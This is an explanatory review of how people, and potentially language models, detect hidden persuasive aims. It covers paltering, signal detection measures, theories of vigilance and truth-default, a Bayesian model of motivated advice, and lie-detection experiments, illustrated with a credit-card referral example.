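# Detecting hidden persuasive or manipulative aims: evidence from people and language models

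## What a concealed aim is and how noticing one is measured

A speaker has a concealed aim when they try to influence a listener for a purpose they keep from that listener. Suppose a neighbour recommends her credit card to you. She accurately praises its cashback and helpful phone line but doesn't mention that the bank will pay her $100 for every new customer who signs up through her link. Earning that bonus is a concealed aim, though she may well like the card too. Psychologists, philosophers and marketing researchers have long studied whether listeners notice such aims. More recently, computer scientists have begun to study whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, notice them too.

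A speaker can hide an aim in several ways. The neighbour could tell a cover story, a false account of why she is talking or asking, such as that she is collecting opinions on bank cards for the residents' newsletter. She could use benign framing, presenting the request as harmless or routine so that its purpose draws no attention, for example by saying that she'll just send the link and it takes two minutes. Or she could make a moral appeal, which gives duty, fairness or concern for others as the reason, by saying that the card donates to the local school and people on this street ought to support it. Only the cover story has to be false. The link may really take two minutes, the bank may really give to the school, and many people who make moral appeals are sincere. If the neighbour talks about the school but has the $100 in mind, the money is an ulterior motive, a self-serving reason behind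 the one she gives.

### Is the neighbour manipulating anyone?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them instead. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, use "persuasion" for both, but separate rational persuasion, which is transparent, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weak points in how someone decides. The disagreement is mostly about words, and Simon's narrower usage is easier to remember. A bigger difficulty is that in many cases, according to Jones and Bergen, no clear line separates rational persuasion from manipulation. Their example is the selective use of facts, which is roughly what the neighbour does.

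Some philosophers argue that influence must be hidden to count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", and a variant by Belohrad, who holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. On Belohrad's account, the neighbour is a manipulator as soon as she poses as a disinterested adviser. But the entry also gives counterexamples. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the guilt-tripper wants. Whitfield replies that manipulators only need to be able to deny their intentions plausibly, but it isn't obvious that nagging requires even that.

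The counterexamples are convincing, so a definition of manipulation has to cover influence that bypasses the listener's judgement as well as influence that deceives. Manipulation and concealed aims therefore overlap, but either can occur without the other. The teenager, for example, manipulates openly. A neighbour who lists every fee, and who would have recommended the card even without a bonus, conceals an aim but gives sound reasons. Her listener still loses a reason to double-check. The same entry suggests that exaggeration probably works best on someone who believes the speaker is an objective adviser, and silence about the bonus lets the listener keep believing that.

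### Misleading without lying

Concealing an aim doesn't require a false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) breaks the traditional definition of lying into four conditions: the liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it. The neighbour doesn't meet the second condition, and neither does Mary in one of the entry's examples. Her boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. Mary answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before.

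Mary's answer is a palter. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. They distinguish it from lying by commission, which is saying something false, and lying by omission, which is failing to disclose something relevant. The traditional definition of lying doesn't include omission. In one of their scenarios, a car has twice failed to start in the past year. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the seller replies that it drives smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. The credit-card neighbour has so far only omitted something. If her listener asks whether she gets anything out of it, and she answers that she has had the card for years and never paid a fee, she is paltering.

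People seem to prefer paltering to lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 online participants to imagine selling that car, with a real $1 bonus if the sale went through. Each chose between an honest email and a misleading one. When the misleading email was an outright lie, 55% sent it, compared with 71% when it was a palter, even though the palter had a 60% chance of producing a sale and the lie an 80% chance. In a separate survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said that they palter in some or most of their negotiations, against 21% for outright lies. The survey figures need a caveat because Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, helped collect the data, according to three of the four co-authors who answered the questions in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, part of a project that traces the data behind her joint papers. The same three say that she did not collect the data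 for the other studies, including the car experiment, and Rogers has posted the survey data publicly.

Philosophers and linguists still disagree about where lying ends and misleading begins. Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* gives the example of a student who tells the dean that the professor was sober at yesterday's lecture. The statement is literally true but implies something false, so most philosophers would call it misleading rather than a lie. Some linguists would count at least some implied falsehoods of this kind as lies, and laypeople's judgments follow the distinction between stated and implied content less closely than philosophers had assumed.

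Detecting a lie means judging whether a speaker believes what she is saying, while detecting an aim means working out why she is saying it. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag the neighbour's remarks about cashback, because she believes them. Conversely, a buyer who swears he can't go above $9,000 may be lying, but his aim of paying less is obvious. So a person's score on a lie-detection test is, by itself, weak evidence of how well that person would detect the neighbour's aim.

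### Noticing, identifying, resisting

Researchers who ask whether a listener "saw through" a speaker may be asking whether the listener noticed that the speaker was hiding something, identified what it was, or resisted it. Resisting means that the listener's beliefs or choices didn't move the way the speaker wanted.

Studies often treat noticing a concealed aim, identifying it and resisting it as the same thing, but each can happen without the others. A listener who finds the neighbour oddly keen, can't think why, and signs up anyway has noticed something but has neither identified the aim nor resisted it. Another listener knows that banks pay for referrals, assumes the neighbour gets something, and signs up without realising that the neighbour kept quiet about it. He has identified the aim without noticing any concealment. A third declines because she already has a card she likes, so she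 resists without suspecting anything.

An experiment that records purchases or changes of opinion measures resistance rather than detection. A low purchase rate may only mean that nobody wanted the product, and a purchase doesn't prove that the buyer missed the aim, since someone who has worked out that there is a bonus can still sensibly conclude that the card is good. Suspicion and identification also need to be scored separately. A listener who says that something felt off, and guesses that the neighbour is about to ask for a loan, was right to be suspicious but wrong about the aim, so whether she counts as a success depends on which question the experimenter asked.

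### Scoring a suspicious listener

To score a judgement about a speaker's aim, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the aim was. Without it, a rating of how manipulative a message seems records only the rater's impression. In the neighbour's case, the bank's referral records would provide ground truth. Checking her claims about cashback would not, because they are accurate whether or not she is paid for the referral. Experimenters usually get ground truth by assigning the aim themselves, which also helps when the speaker is a language model. A researcher who has instructed a model to push a product knows what it was set up to do, even though Jones and Bergen describe an unsettled argument over whether such systems have beliefs or intentions in any useful sense.

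Given ground truth, the standard tools come from signal detection theory, a body of methods for describing how well an observer picks out a signal against background noise. The hit rate is the share of messages with a hidden aim that the listener flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest messages that she flags as well. Phishing research is a convenient model, since the researchers know which emails are attacks. In a test in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, participants rated 40 emails from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious", and a rating on the suspicious side counted as a hit if the email was phishing. (Labels vary between fields. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* the signal is truth, so a "false alarm" there means believing a false story.)

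If 10 of 100 messages hide an aim, the base rate is 10%. A listener with a 60% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate flags 6 of those 10 messages and 18 of the 90 honest ones, so only 6 of her 24 suspicions (25%) are right. Her overall accuracy is 78%, from 6 hits and 72 honest messages left unflagged, which is lower than the 90% she would score by never suspecting anyone.

That looks absurd, because she clearly can tell the messages apart to some degree and he isn't trying. The measure that captures her ability is sensitivity, written *d′*, which *Debriefing works*, a study of memory for fake news, calculates as the difference between the standardised rates of hits and false alarms. Standardising turns each percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 60% sits at 0.25 and a rate of 20% at −0.84, so

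*d′* = 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1

The calculation assumes that every message seems suspicious to the listener to some degree, and that messages with a hidden aim seem more suspicious on average than messages without one. *d′* is the distance between the two averages. A *d′* of zero means the listener can't tell the two kinds of message apart.

How fishy a message must seem before she says so is a separate matter, her response threshold. *Misinformation effects in an online sample* measures it with a statistic called *c*, which picks up a general tendency to give one answer whatever the item. The table keeps *d′* at 1.1 and the base rate at 10%, and moves only the threshold. (The figures follow from the standard model, with two bell curves of equal width.)

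| Listener | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Suspicions that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to suspect | 29% | 5% | 39% | 88% |
| The listener above | 60% | 20% | 25% | 78% |
| Quick to suspect | 86% | 50% | 16% | 54% |
| Never suspects | 0% | 0% | none voiced | 90% |

The person who is quick to suspect catches nearly three times as many hidden aims as the person who is slow to suspect, but is no better at telling messages with hidden aims from honest ones. Which of them does better depends on whether missing a scam does more harm than wrongly suspecting an honest person.

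The base rate also makes a large difference. If 50 of the 100 messages hide an aim, the listener from the example makes 30 hits and 10 false alarms. Three quarters of her suspicions are now right, and her 70% accuracy beats the 50% she would get by never suspecting anyone, though her abilities haven't changed. Results from experiments with an even mix therefore don't carry over directly to settings where most people are honest.

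Base rates also complicate the measurement of truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest more often than the evidence warrants. Many studies measure it by how far the share of "honest" verdicts exceeds 50%. When 10 of 100 messages have hidden aims, the listener judges 76 honest. She is truth-biased by this measure, even though 90 of the messages were honest and she trusted too few of them.

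### When the question plants the suspicion

Asking people whether a message was manipulative is the obvious way to measure whether they noticed a hidden aim, but those who answer "yes" may have suspected manipulation only when they read the question. According to truth-default theory, people don't consider whether a message is honest unless something prompts them to (Levine, 2026, *Automated Trust*), and a researcher's pointed question is a fairly strong prompt. *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) describes spontaneous judgements of honesty as infrequent.

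Research on misinformation suggests how heightened suspicion can affect measures of detection. Bad News and Go Viral! are online games designed to help players spot misinformation. In early evaluations, players rated how reliable or manipulative news items seemed, both before and after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2022), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed those data with signal detection methods. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players had become more likely to answer "false" to all of them, but no better at telling them apart.

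*Re-examining the bad news game* reports two exceptions among the Bad News data sets, but found no evidence of better discrimination in its own test with Indian headlines. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* leaves open whether players came to see the items as less true or just used the rating scale differently. If an evaluation had looked only at the fake items, a lower threshold for judging items fake would have looked like better discrimination. The parallel is loose because a game is not a survey question, but a study that asks about manipulation only for messages with hidden aims risks the same mistake.

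Researchers can correct for this by asking the same question about honest messages. Suppose 40% of readers call the neighbour's pitch manipulative. If 30% say the same about a pitch from a neighbour who gets no bonus, most of the apparent detection came from the question itself or from a general dislike of sales pitches. Researchers can also begin with an open question, such as what the reader made of the conversation, and ask directly about manipulation later. Open questions undercount detection, though, because people keep suspicions to themselves out of politeness or because nobody seemed interested in hearing them.

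If the two neighbours use exactly the same words, no one reading the transcript can tell them apart better than chance, and anyone who does better in person is using something other than the words. Language models are usually in the transcript reader's position. A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from hundreds of billions of words or more. Its input is typically the text of the conversation, together with any instructions and documents its operator has added. That input usually doesn't include the speaker's face or voice, knowledge gained from living next door to the speaker for years, or information from the bank about the $100.

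## Theories of how listeners infer a speaker's motives

A listener who can't see the bank's records must infer from other clues whether the neighbour gains anything by recommending her credit card. Researchers in marketing, cognitive science and communication have proposed four main theories of how people do this. The theories differ most on when a listener starts to think about motives. A more recent mathematical model addresses how far to believe a recommendation once the listener has some idea of what the speaker stands to gain.

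### What makes a listener think about motives

Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that research on persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. Their model centres on persuasion knowledge, which is what a person knows about persuaders' goals and tactics and uses to recognise and handle them. People build it up over years of dealing with salespeople and watching advertisements. Once they recognise a remark as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. For example, people hear "It only takes two minutes" as a helpful detail when a friend says it, but as a push for a quick yes when it comes from someone on commission.

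On this account, a listener detects a hidden aim when the pitch resembles one she has learned to recognise. A neighbour chatting over the fence doesn't look much like a salesperson, so her aim should be harder to detect there than in a bank branch. Marketing researchers have since tested how shoppers interpret salespeople's motives, and *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, a paper on advertising, suggests that the visibility of manipulative intent matters. People focused on avoiding losses and people focused on gains rated the advertised brand differently only when there were some hints of manipulative intent but it wasn't obvious. In that case, making people suspicious beforehand led the gain-focused group to rate the brand much as the more cautious group did.

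Persuasion knowledge can also be wrong. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as familiarity with common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. Someone who assumes that every compliment from a shop assistant is a sales tactic will misjudge the sincere ones. But recognising a tactic doesn't always make people sceptical, and can lead them to trust the persuader if they find the tactic credible.

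Sperber and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), treat wariness as part of ordinary understanding. They argue, partly on evolutionary grounds, that people ought to have ways of checking what they hear, because listening to others benefits them only if they aren't misled too often. Listeners can check whether a message fits with what they already believe. They can also judge the source by considering whether the speaker knows the subject and why she is speaking. This vigilance doesn't require constant suspicion. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust each other not to collide but still watch enough to step aside in time.

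If listeners are vigilant in this way, a speaker caught lying loses their trust, so she has good reason to mislead them with true statements that she can defend later. Epistemic vigilance may therefore lead speakers with hidden aims to use the kind of paltering that Rogers and colleagues studied, which listeners can't detect by checking the facts.

Truth-default theory, which Levine set out in 2014, holds that listeners believe what they are told until something triggers doubt. This usually works because most people are honest most of the time. Triggers include an obvious motive to deceive, a shifty manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts and a warning from a third party. Even then, listeners conclude that the speaker is deceiving them only if the evidence seems strong enough.

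A neighbour who hides her bonus hides the obvious motive that could make listeners suspicious. The other triggers for suspicion are also unlikely to help, because her remarks about cashback are true and she believes them. Of the four theories, truth-default theory therefore offers the least hope of detecting concealed aims, because it implies that most listeners will never wonder whether the speaker has one.

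Levine and Sperber's group both expect listeners to be more careful when a speaker has a visible motive. They disagree about what happens when nothing looks wrong. Sperber's group thinks listeners still monitor the speaker slightly, whereas Levine thinks they are in a truth default and don't. An experiment to settle this is hard to design, because asking people what they thought of the speaker may create the suspicion the researcher wants to measure.

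Buller and Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory (1996) describes how deception unfolds over a conversation. A deceiver manages what she reveals, how she behaves and how she comes across, but she may still show signs of strain. The listener also shows doubt, through a frown or a pointed question, and the deceiver adjusts. If you ask the neighbour whether other cards have the same cashback, she might mention a small drawback of her card to sound balanced. In a longer conversation, the listener therefore gets more evidence, but the speaker also learns more about what the listener doubts.

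Critics have objected that interpersonal deception theory is hard to refute because it is a long list of propositions without one mechanism to explain them. Its emphasis on live exchange still matters for research methods, since someone who reads a single message from a stranger can't question the speaker and see how she reacts.

### A model of a rational listener

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, set out a way to calculate how far to trust the neighbour, which none of the four theories provides. They work within the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a listener assumes the speaker chose a remark for a purpose and reasons backwards from that choice. Earlier models of this kind assumed that the speaker was either purely cooperative or purely adversarial, whereas theirs allows for anything in between.

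Their speaker cares about a blend of two rewards, her own and the listener's, if the listener takes some action such as signing up for the card:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Lambda (λ) stands for the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 she cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about herself.

She then decides what to say. For each possible remark *u*, she imagines a naive listener who takes it at face value, and works out the joint reward she can expect from what that listener would do. The higher it is, the more likely she is to make the remark:

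P(*u*) ∝ exp(β × expected joint reward after *u*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how reliably the speaker picks the better remark. She chooses at random when β is zero, and almost always chooses the remark that best serves her mix of goals when β is very large.

The actual listener isn't naive. She runs the speaker's reasoning in reverse, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

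P(listener's reward | *u*) ∝ P(*u* | both rewards, λ) × P(listener's reward) × P(speaker's reward) × P(λ)

The first term on the right is the speaker's choice rule. The other three are the listener's prior beliefs about how good the card is, what the neighbour gains from a sign-up, and how much the neighbour cares about her. If she is unsure about either of the last two, she averages over the possibilities.

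The model's main prediction is an effect that statisticians call explaining away. The neighbour might recommend a card because it is good for you or because she profits when you sign up. Once you learn about her bonus, it is enough to explain the recommendation, so you have less reason to infer that the card is good. The bonus is not evidence that the card is bad, but a selfish neighbour would recommend it either way, so you learn very little from her recommendation. A benevolent neighbour would hesitate to recommend a bad card even for money, so her recommendation keeps most of its value as evidence.

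A simplified example illustrates the sizes involved, using numbers that don't come from Oktar and colleagues. Suppose the card is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to the listener, and the only alternative is a card worth nothing to either party. A bonus, if there is one, is worth 1 to the neighbour. The naive listener always follows advice, and β is 5.

Take a fairly selfish neighbour, with λ = 0.2, who gets no bonus. If the card is good, recommending it has a joint reward of 0.2, against 0 for the alternative, and by the choice rule she recommends it 73% of the time. If the card is worthless she has no preference, and recommends it 50% of the time. After hearing her recommendation, the listener should believe that the card is good with probability

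0.73 / (0.73 + 0.50) ≈ 0.59

With a bonus, the joint reward from recommending the card rises to 1.0 if it is good and 0.8 if it is worthless. The neighbour recommends a good card 99% of the time and a worthless one 98% of the time, so a recommendation leaves the listener at her initial 0.50 probability that the card is good. The table also includes a benevolent neighbour, with λ = 0.95.

| Neighbour | Belief that the card is good, no bonus | Belief when the listener knows of a bonus |
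|---|---|---|
| Selfish (λ = 0.2) | .59 | .50 |
| Benevolent (λ = 0.95) | .66 | .64 |

In this simplified case, even a perfectly kind and careful adviser can't raise the belief above two thirds, because a speaker with two worthless cards to choose from picks one at random. This is why the benevolent neighbour's figures may look low.

### Do people reason this way?

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two preregistered experiments on the model (the researchers recorded their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data). In the first, conducted online, 626 adults in the United States each read about one of three decisions: choosing a credit card, buying a house or taking a prescription. In the credit-card version, an informant said they had done a lot of research, recommended the "DoubleCash" card and passed on a sign-up link. The informant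 was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and the referral bonus was nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000.

Every participant judged all 16 combinations of informant and incentive, rating on a seven-point scale whether the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. Afterwards they rated how much each informant cared about them and how good each bonus would be to get. The researchers fed those ratings into the model and compared its predictions with the participants' judgements of the card.

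People discounted advice more as the bonus grew, and less when the informant was close to them. Across the 16 combinations, the average judgement correlated with the model's prediction at .96 for the credit card, .94 for the house and .99 for the prescription. Averaging removes a lot of noise, though, and the mean correlation for individual participants was .60. The model explained about 32% of the variation in their answers.

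A much cruder rule, which simply subtracts the size of the incentive from the informant's benevolence, makes almost the same predictions for the first experiment as the full model. It also explained about 32% of the variation in people's answers, and it scored much better on a standard measure that penalises complexity, because tiny differences in accuracy added up over about 10,000 answers. The full model was better at predicting one detail: the same increase in bonus reduced trust less when the informant was kinder. Still, high correlations in this experiment are weak evidence that people reason backwards through a speaker's choices.

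The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 555 people, in which the subtraction rule should fail. They changed the stories so that speaker and listener gained together. In one story, the two parties split the referral bonus equally; in another, the houses with the highest commissions were also selling at steep discounts; and in the third, drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. In these versions, larger incentives made people believe the advice more. The model's correlation with average judgements was .96 in all three settings. The subtraction rule's correlations were −.59, −.21 and −.49, so it tended to predict the reverse of people's judgements.

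The shared-payoff result rules out the idea that people automatically mark down anyone who is being paid. It is less clear how much we can learn from it about how people read motives. In the model, when payoffs are shared, the neighbour's gain changes the listener's starting belief about her own gain. In the simplified case, suppose this link is halfway between independent and perfectly matched payoffs. Before the neighbour speaks, the listener should put the chance that the card is good at .75 if there is a bonus and .25 if there isn't. After a selfish neighbour's recommendation, the figures are .75 and .33. The bonus therefore makes a large difference to the listener's belief, and the selfish neighbour's recommendation adds almost nothing.

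Something similar may have happened with the participants. Half of a $1,000 bonus makes a card a better choice regardless of what anyone says about it, and a doctor's payment for past success is as much evidence of her skill as of her motives. The researchers also helped participants considerably by explaining why the payoffs went together, and they excluded 83 people who hadn't understood this.

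### When nobody mentions the bonus

In both experiments the researchers told participants what each informant stood to gain, so the close fit shows that people make good use of motives they know about, not that they can discover motives a speaker hides. The design also invited comparison, because participants rated the same recommendation with bonuses of $0, $10, $100 and $1,000 and could hardly miss what the study was about. In Levine's terms, the researchers had given participants a trigger for suspicion.

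The model can represent hidden incentives through the listener's prior belief about what the speaker gains. Suppose the selfish neighbour in the simplified case gets a bonus but doesn't mention it. A listener who thinks there is a 10% chance of a bonus should end up believing that the card is good with probability .58. She would be at .59 if she had never considered a bonus and at .50 if she had known about it, so mild suspicion gives her almost no protection. Even a listener who thought there was a 50% chance of a bonus would only come down to .54.

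Hearing the recommendation should also make her a little more suspicious, since people with a bonus recommend cards more often than people without one. Her estimate of the chance of a bonus should rise from 10% to about 15%. This is a weak form of detection, and neither experiment measured whether people make this inference.

A speaker can also change the listener's estimate of λ by seeming benevolent. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested language models against Oktar and colleagues' model in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* They note that manipulators can get around vigilance by building a relationship or appealing to reciprocity. In the simplified case, this works better than hiding the money. If the listener mistakes the selfish neighbour for a benevolent one, her belief in the recommendation is .64 even when she can see the bonus, compared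 with .58 if she sees the neighbour as selfish and only suspects a bonus. The model starts from a given opinion of the neighbour's kindness, so it can't correct that opinion if the neighbour has spent months cultivating it.

### Choosing which truths to tell

The informants in Oktar and colleagues' stories only recommend something. Most persuaders also give reasons, and they can mislead by choosing which ones to give. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) models listeners who face such speakers. In its example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

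In one model, credulous listeners assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them, while vigilant listeners allowed for bias. Credulous listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but persuaders misled them easily. Vigilant listeners came closer to the truth even when the speaker's only goal was to persuade, though they took longer. Whether vigilance is worth the slower learning depends on how many speakers have an agenda.

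The vigilant listeners did better because they considered what else the speaker could have said. If most of the patients had improved, an investigator with a drug to promote would have said "most", so "some" was presumably the strongest claim he could truthfully make. The same reasoning explains why a weak argument can backfire, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. If the neighbour can find nothing to praise but the bank's helpful phone line, a listener who knows she is selling the card may think less of it, while one who thinks she is a disinterested friend has no reason to.

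Fang and colleagues built those listeners to reason about omissions, and people may not do the same. *Selective truths* (2026), by Fang, Guan and colleagues, examines how speakers mislead with true statements and whether listeners notice. The near-perfect correlations in Oktar and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether people reason about omissions, because the task was much easier. Their participants read the size of the bonus on the screen, whereas a listener who hears a selective truth has to think of both the agenda and the missing facts herself.

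A listener may also miss a hidden motive because she can't follow enough layers of reasoning about what the speaker is thinking. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) models listeners who reason about other minds to a depth of two at most, a limit based on evidence that players in strategic games rarely go deeper. The framework concerns false news claims, so applying it to hidden agendas is speculative. To detect the investigator's motive, a listener has to think about what he wants her to conclude. If he expects that and includes one unflattering result to look impartial, she also has to think about what he expects her to think.

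## Lie-detection experiments with people and the methods they tested

Psychologists have studied lies far more than concealed aims, and their experiments show how much a listener can learn from a stranger's words and manner. Oktar and colleagues told participants what each speaker stood to gain, whereas lie-detection researchers usually withhold that information and only ask participants to work out who is lying.

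In the standard experiment, some participants act as senders. Each makes a short statement, and the experimenter decides who lies and who tells the truth, so the correct answers are known. Other participants, the judges, have never met the senders. They watch, hear or read the statements and call each one true or false. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges in total. In a typical experiment, 41 judges considered 16 statements, each made by a different sender and lasting just under a minute. Half of the statements were lies.

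### Slightly better than tossing a coin

On average the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. They correctly classified 47% of lies, which is their hit rate, and 61% of truths, which gives a false-alarm rate of 39%. Bond and DePaulo estimated the judges' average sensitivity, *d′*, at 0.24, compared with 1.1 for the listener in the first section's example.

Accuracy varies surprisingly little between groups of judges. Fewer than one in seven groups averaged more than 60%, and the best averaged 73%. The extreme averages came from experiments with few judgements, so chance is the most likely explanation for the occasional report of 70%. Judges differ more in how suspicious they are than in how well they detect lies. Where they caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. Experience doesn't seem to help. In 19 studies, police officers, auditors and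 other professionals were no more accurate than other people judging the same messages.

Because judges do better on truths than on lies, their accuracy depends on how many of the statements are true:

accuracy = 0.61 × share of truths + 0.47 × share of lies

If nine in ten statements are true, overall accuracy is 0.61 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.1 = 59.6%. If only one in ten is true, it is 48.4%. The table includes two more comparisons calculated from the same two rates.

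| Share of lies | Judges' accuracy | Accuracy of believing everyone | "Lie" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 90% | 12% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 10% | 92% |

The judges score best where lies are rare, but their accusations are almost worthless there.

The formula assumes that people are equally suspicious everywhere. Bond and DePaulo doubt this, pointing out that liars who can choose where to lie should pick places where people are trusting. Still, *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* reports three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, in which accuracy rose linearly with the base rate of honest messages when experimenters varied it. This held whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it.

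Judges in these experiments may not try very hard, but those in *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) could win $5 for a correct verdict. In the study, 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos, one describing a real news story and the other an invented one. Then 193 online judges each watched 20 of the videos, knowing that half of the full set were false and that the senders earned money by being believed. They believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones, for an accuracy of 52%. The senders had predicted that judges would believe 67% of their true videos.

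### Why demeanour helps so little

There is only poor evidence that nerves or a shifty gaze reveal a liar, though many people think they can spot one this way. Levine notes that people across cultures, religions and languages believe liars avoid eye contact. In 2003 DePaulo and colleagues pooled 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues differ between liars and truth-tellers. Most cues had no connection with lying, and the rest generally had weak ones. According to Markey and colleagues (2022), who studied emergency calls about homicides, single cues correlate with everyday lying at between .00 and .31, with a median of .05. A correlation of .05 accounts for 0.25% of the difference between lies and truths.

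Even the weak cues may be overestimated. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, simulated a field that runs small studies and publishes mainly the ones that find an effect. A small study of a faint cue tends to reach statistical significance only when it overestimates the cue, so the published average comes out too high. His simulations suggest that many of the reported effects are greatly inflated.

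Judges might fail to detect lies because they rely on the wrong cues, or because few reliable cues exist. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations by comparing the cues associated with judges' verdicts to those associated with actual lies. For example, judges tended to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent. The two sets of cues overlapped a good deal, and Hartwig and Bond concluded that the main problem is that lies produce only weak cues. If so, teaching people better cues can't help much.

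Bond and DePaulo suggest that liars give so little away because most of them find their lies easy to justify. People justify their own lies easily too, yet they imagine that other liars feel guilty and afraid. They add that an honest person who badly wants to be believed may look tormented. Judges who saw only silent video believed 54% of the statements from senders with no special reason to succeed, but 47% of those from motivated senders. Motivated senders didn't sound any less truthful, so the suspicion seems to come from how they look.

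Demeanour is a weak cue to lying, which is partly reassuring for anyone trying to detect a concealed aim from a transcript alone. Judges detect lies less accurately from silent video than from a transcript. *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* also found no benefit from access to nonverbal behaviour, but attending only to informative cues improved lie detection.

### Interviews that make lying harder

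Liars rarely show clear signs of lying, so researchers have looked for questions that liars and truth-tellers answer differently. They have also trained judges to focus on what people say. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, put accuracy with the better-supported methods at around 70%, and add that practitioners often consider this too low for decisions that affect someone's life.

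The strategic use of evidence is a technique for interviewers who have evidence that the suspect doesn't know they have. Suppose the police have found a man's fingerprints on a briefcase from which someone stole a wallet. The interviewer doesn't mention the fingerprints and asks him to describe his day, then asks whether he noticed or touched a briefcase. An innocent man who moved it to reach a shelf has no reason to leave that out. A thief will probably avoid mentioning the briefcase or deny touching it, and then his account contradicts the evidence. When Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested the technique in 2006, police trainees who had learned it identified 85% of mock suspects correctly, compared with 56% for trainees who hadn't.

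That first result is well above Loconte and colleagues' 70%, but it depends on favourable conditions. The interviewer needs evidence that a guilty person would want to explain away, and she loses her advantage if the suspect guesses what it is. A customer listening to a sales pitch rarely has such evidence.

Another approach increases the interviewee's mental load. Lying often takes more effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and watch the listener's reaction. If the interviewer adds another demanding task, such as telling the story backwards, a liar should have less capacity left for the lie. He may then hesitate more or give fewer details than someone recalling a real event.

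A weakness of methods such as asking people to tell their story backwards is that they assume lying is hard. Some psychologists argue that everyday lies are often scripted and take less effort than a scrupulously accurate answer. Bond and DePaulo found that judges were slightly worse at telling truths from lies when the people they were judging had had time to plan. A liar can also move a real memory to a different date, which leaves very little to invent when telling it backwards.

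Diagnostic questioning uses questions that honest and dishonest people would answer differently in a given situation. Levine and colleagues tested this with a trivia game for a cash prize. The experimenter left the room, a partner secretly working for the researchers suggested looking at the answers, and some players cheated. An interviewer then questioned each player. In a 2014 paper, an expert interviewer judged all 33 players correctly, and students who watched the recordings scored 79%. Five other experts were right about cheating in 98% of 89 interviews.

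These are by far the best scores in this literature, and the second experiment replicated the first with new interviewers. But the experts knew the game and exactly what cheating would have involved, and they could press for a confession. Interviewing methods called "strategic" don't always do this well. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, 22 interviewers correctly cleared 71% of innocent suspects but caught only 40% of guilty ones, an average of about 55%.

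### Methods that code the words

Other researchers analyze the statement after the interview, without changing how the interview is conducted. Criteria-Based Content Analysis grew out of work on children's testimony in sexual abuse cases. Trained coders score a statement for features that invented accounts are supposed to lack, such as unusual details or spontaneous corrections. Reality Monitoring, another coding scheme, is based on the idea from memory research that memories of real events contain more information about sights, sounds, places and times than memories of imagined events.

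The verifiability approach focuses on details an investigator could check. Liars want to sound detailed but don't want to be caught, so they should prefer details like "a man in a blue coat walked past" to "I paid by card at 6.15". A coder counts the checkable details and treats a low count as a possible sign of lying. Loconte and colleagues describe an attempt to automate this for hotel reviews, using the proportion of distinct names of people, places and similar items as a stand-in for checkable details. Given one honest and one fake review, the measure would correctly identify the fake about two times in three.

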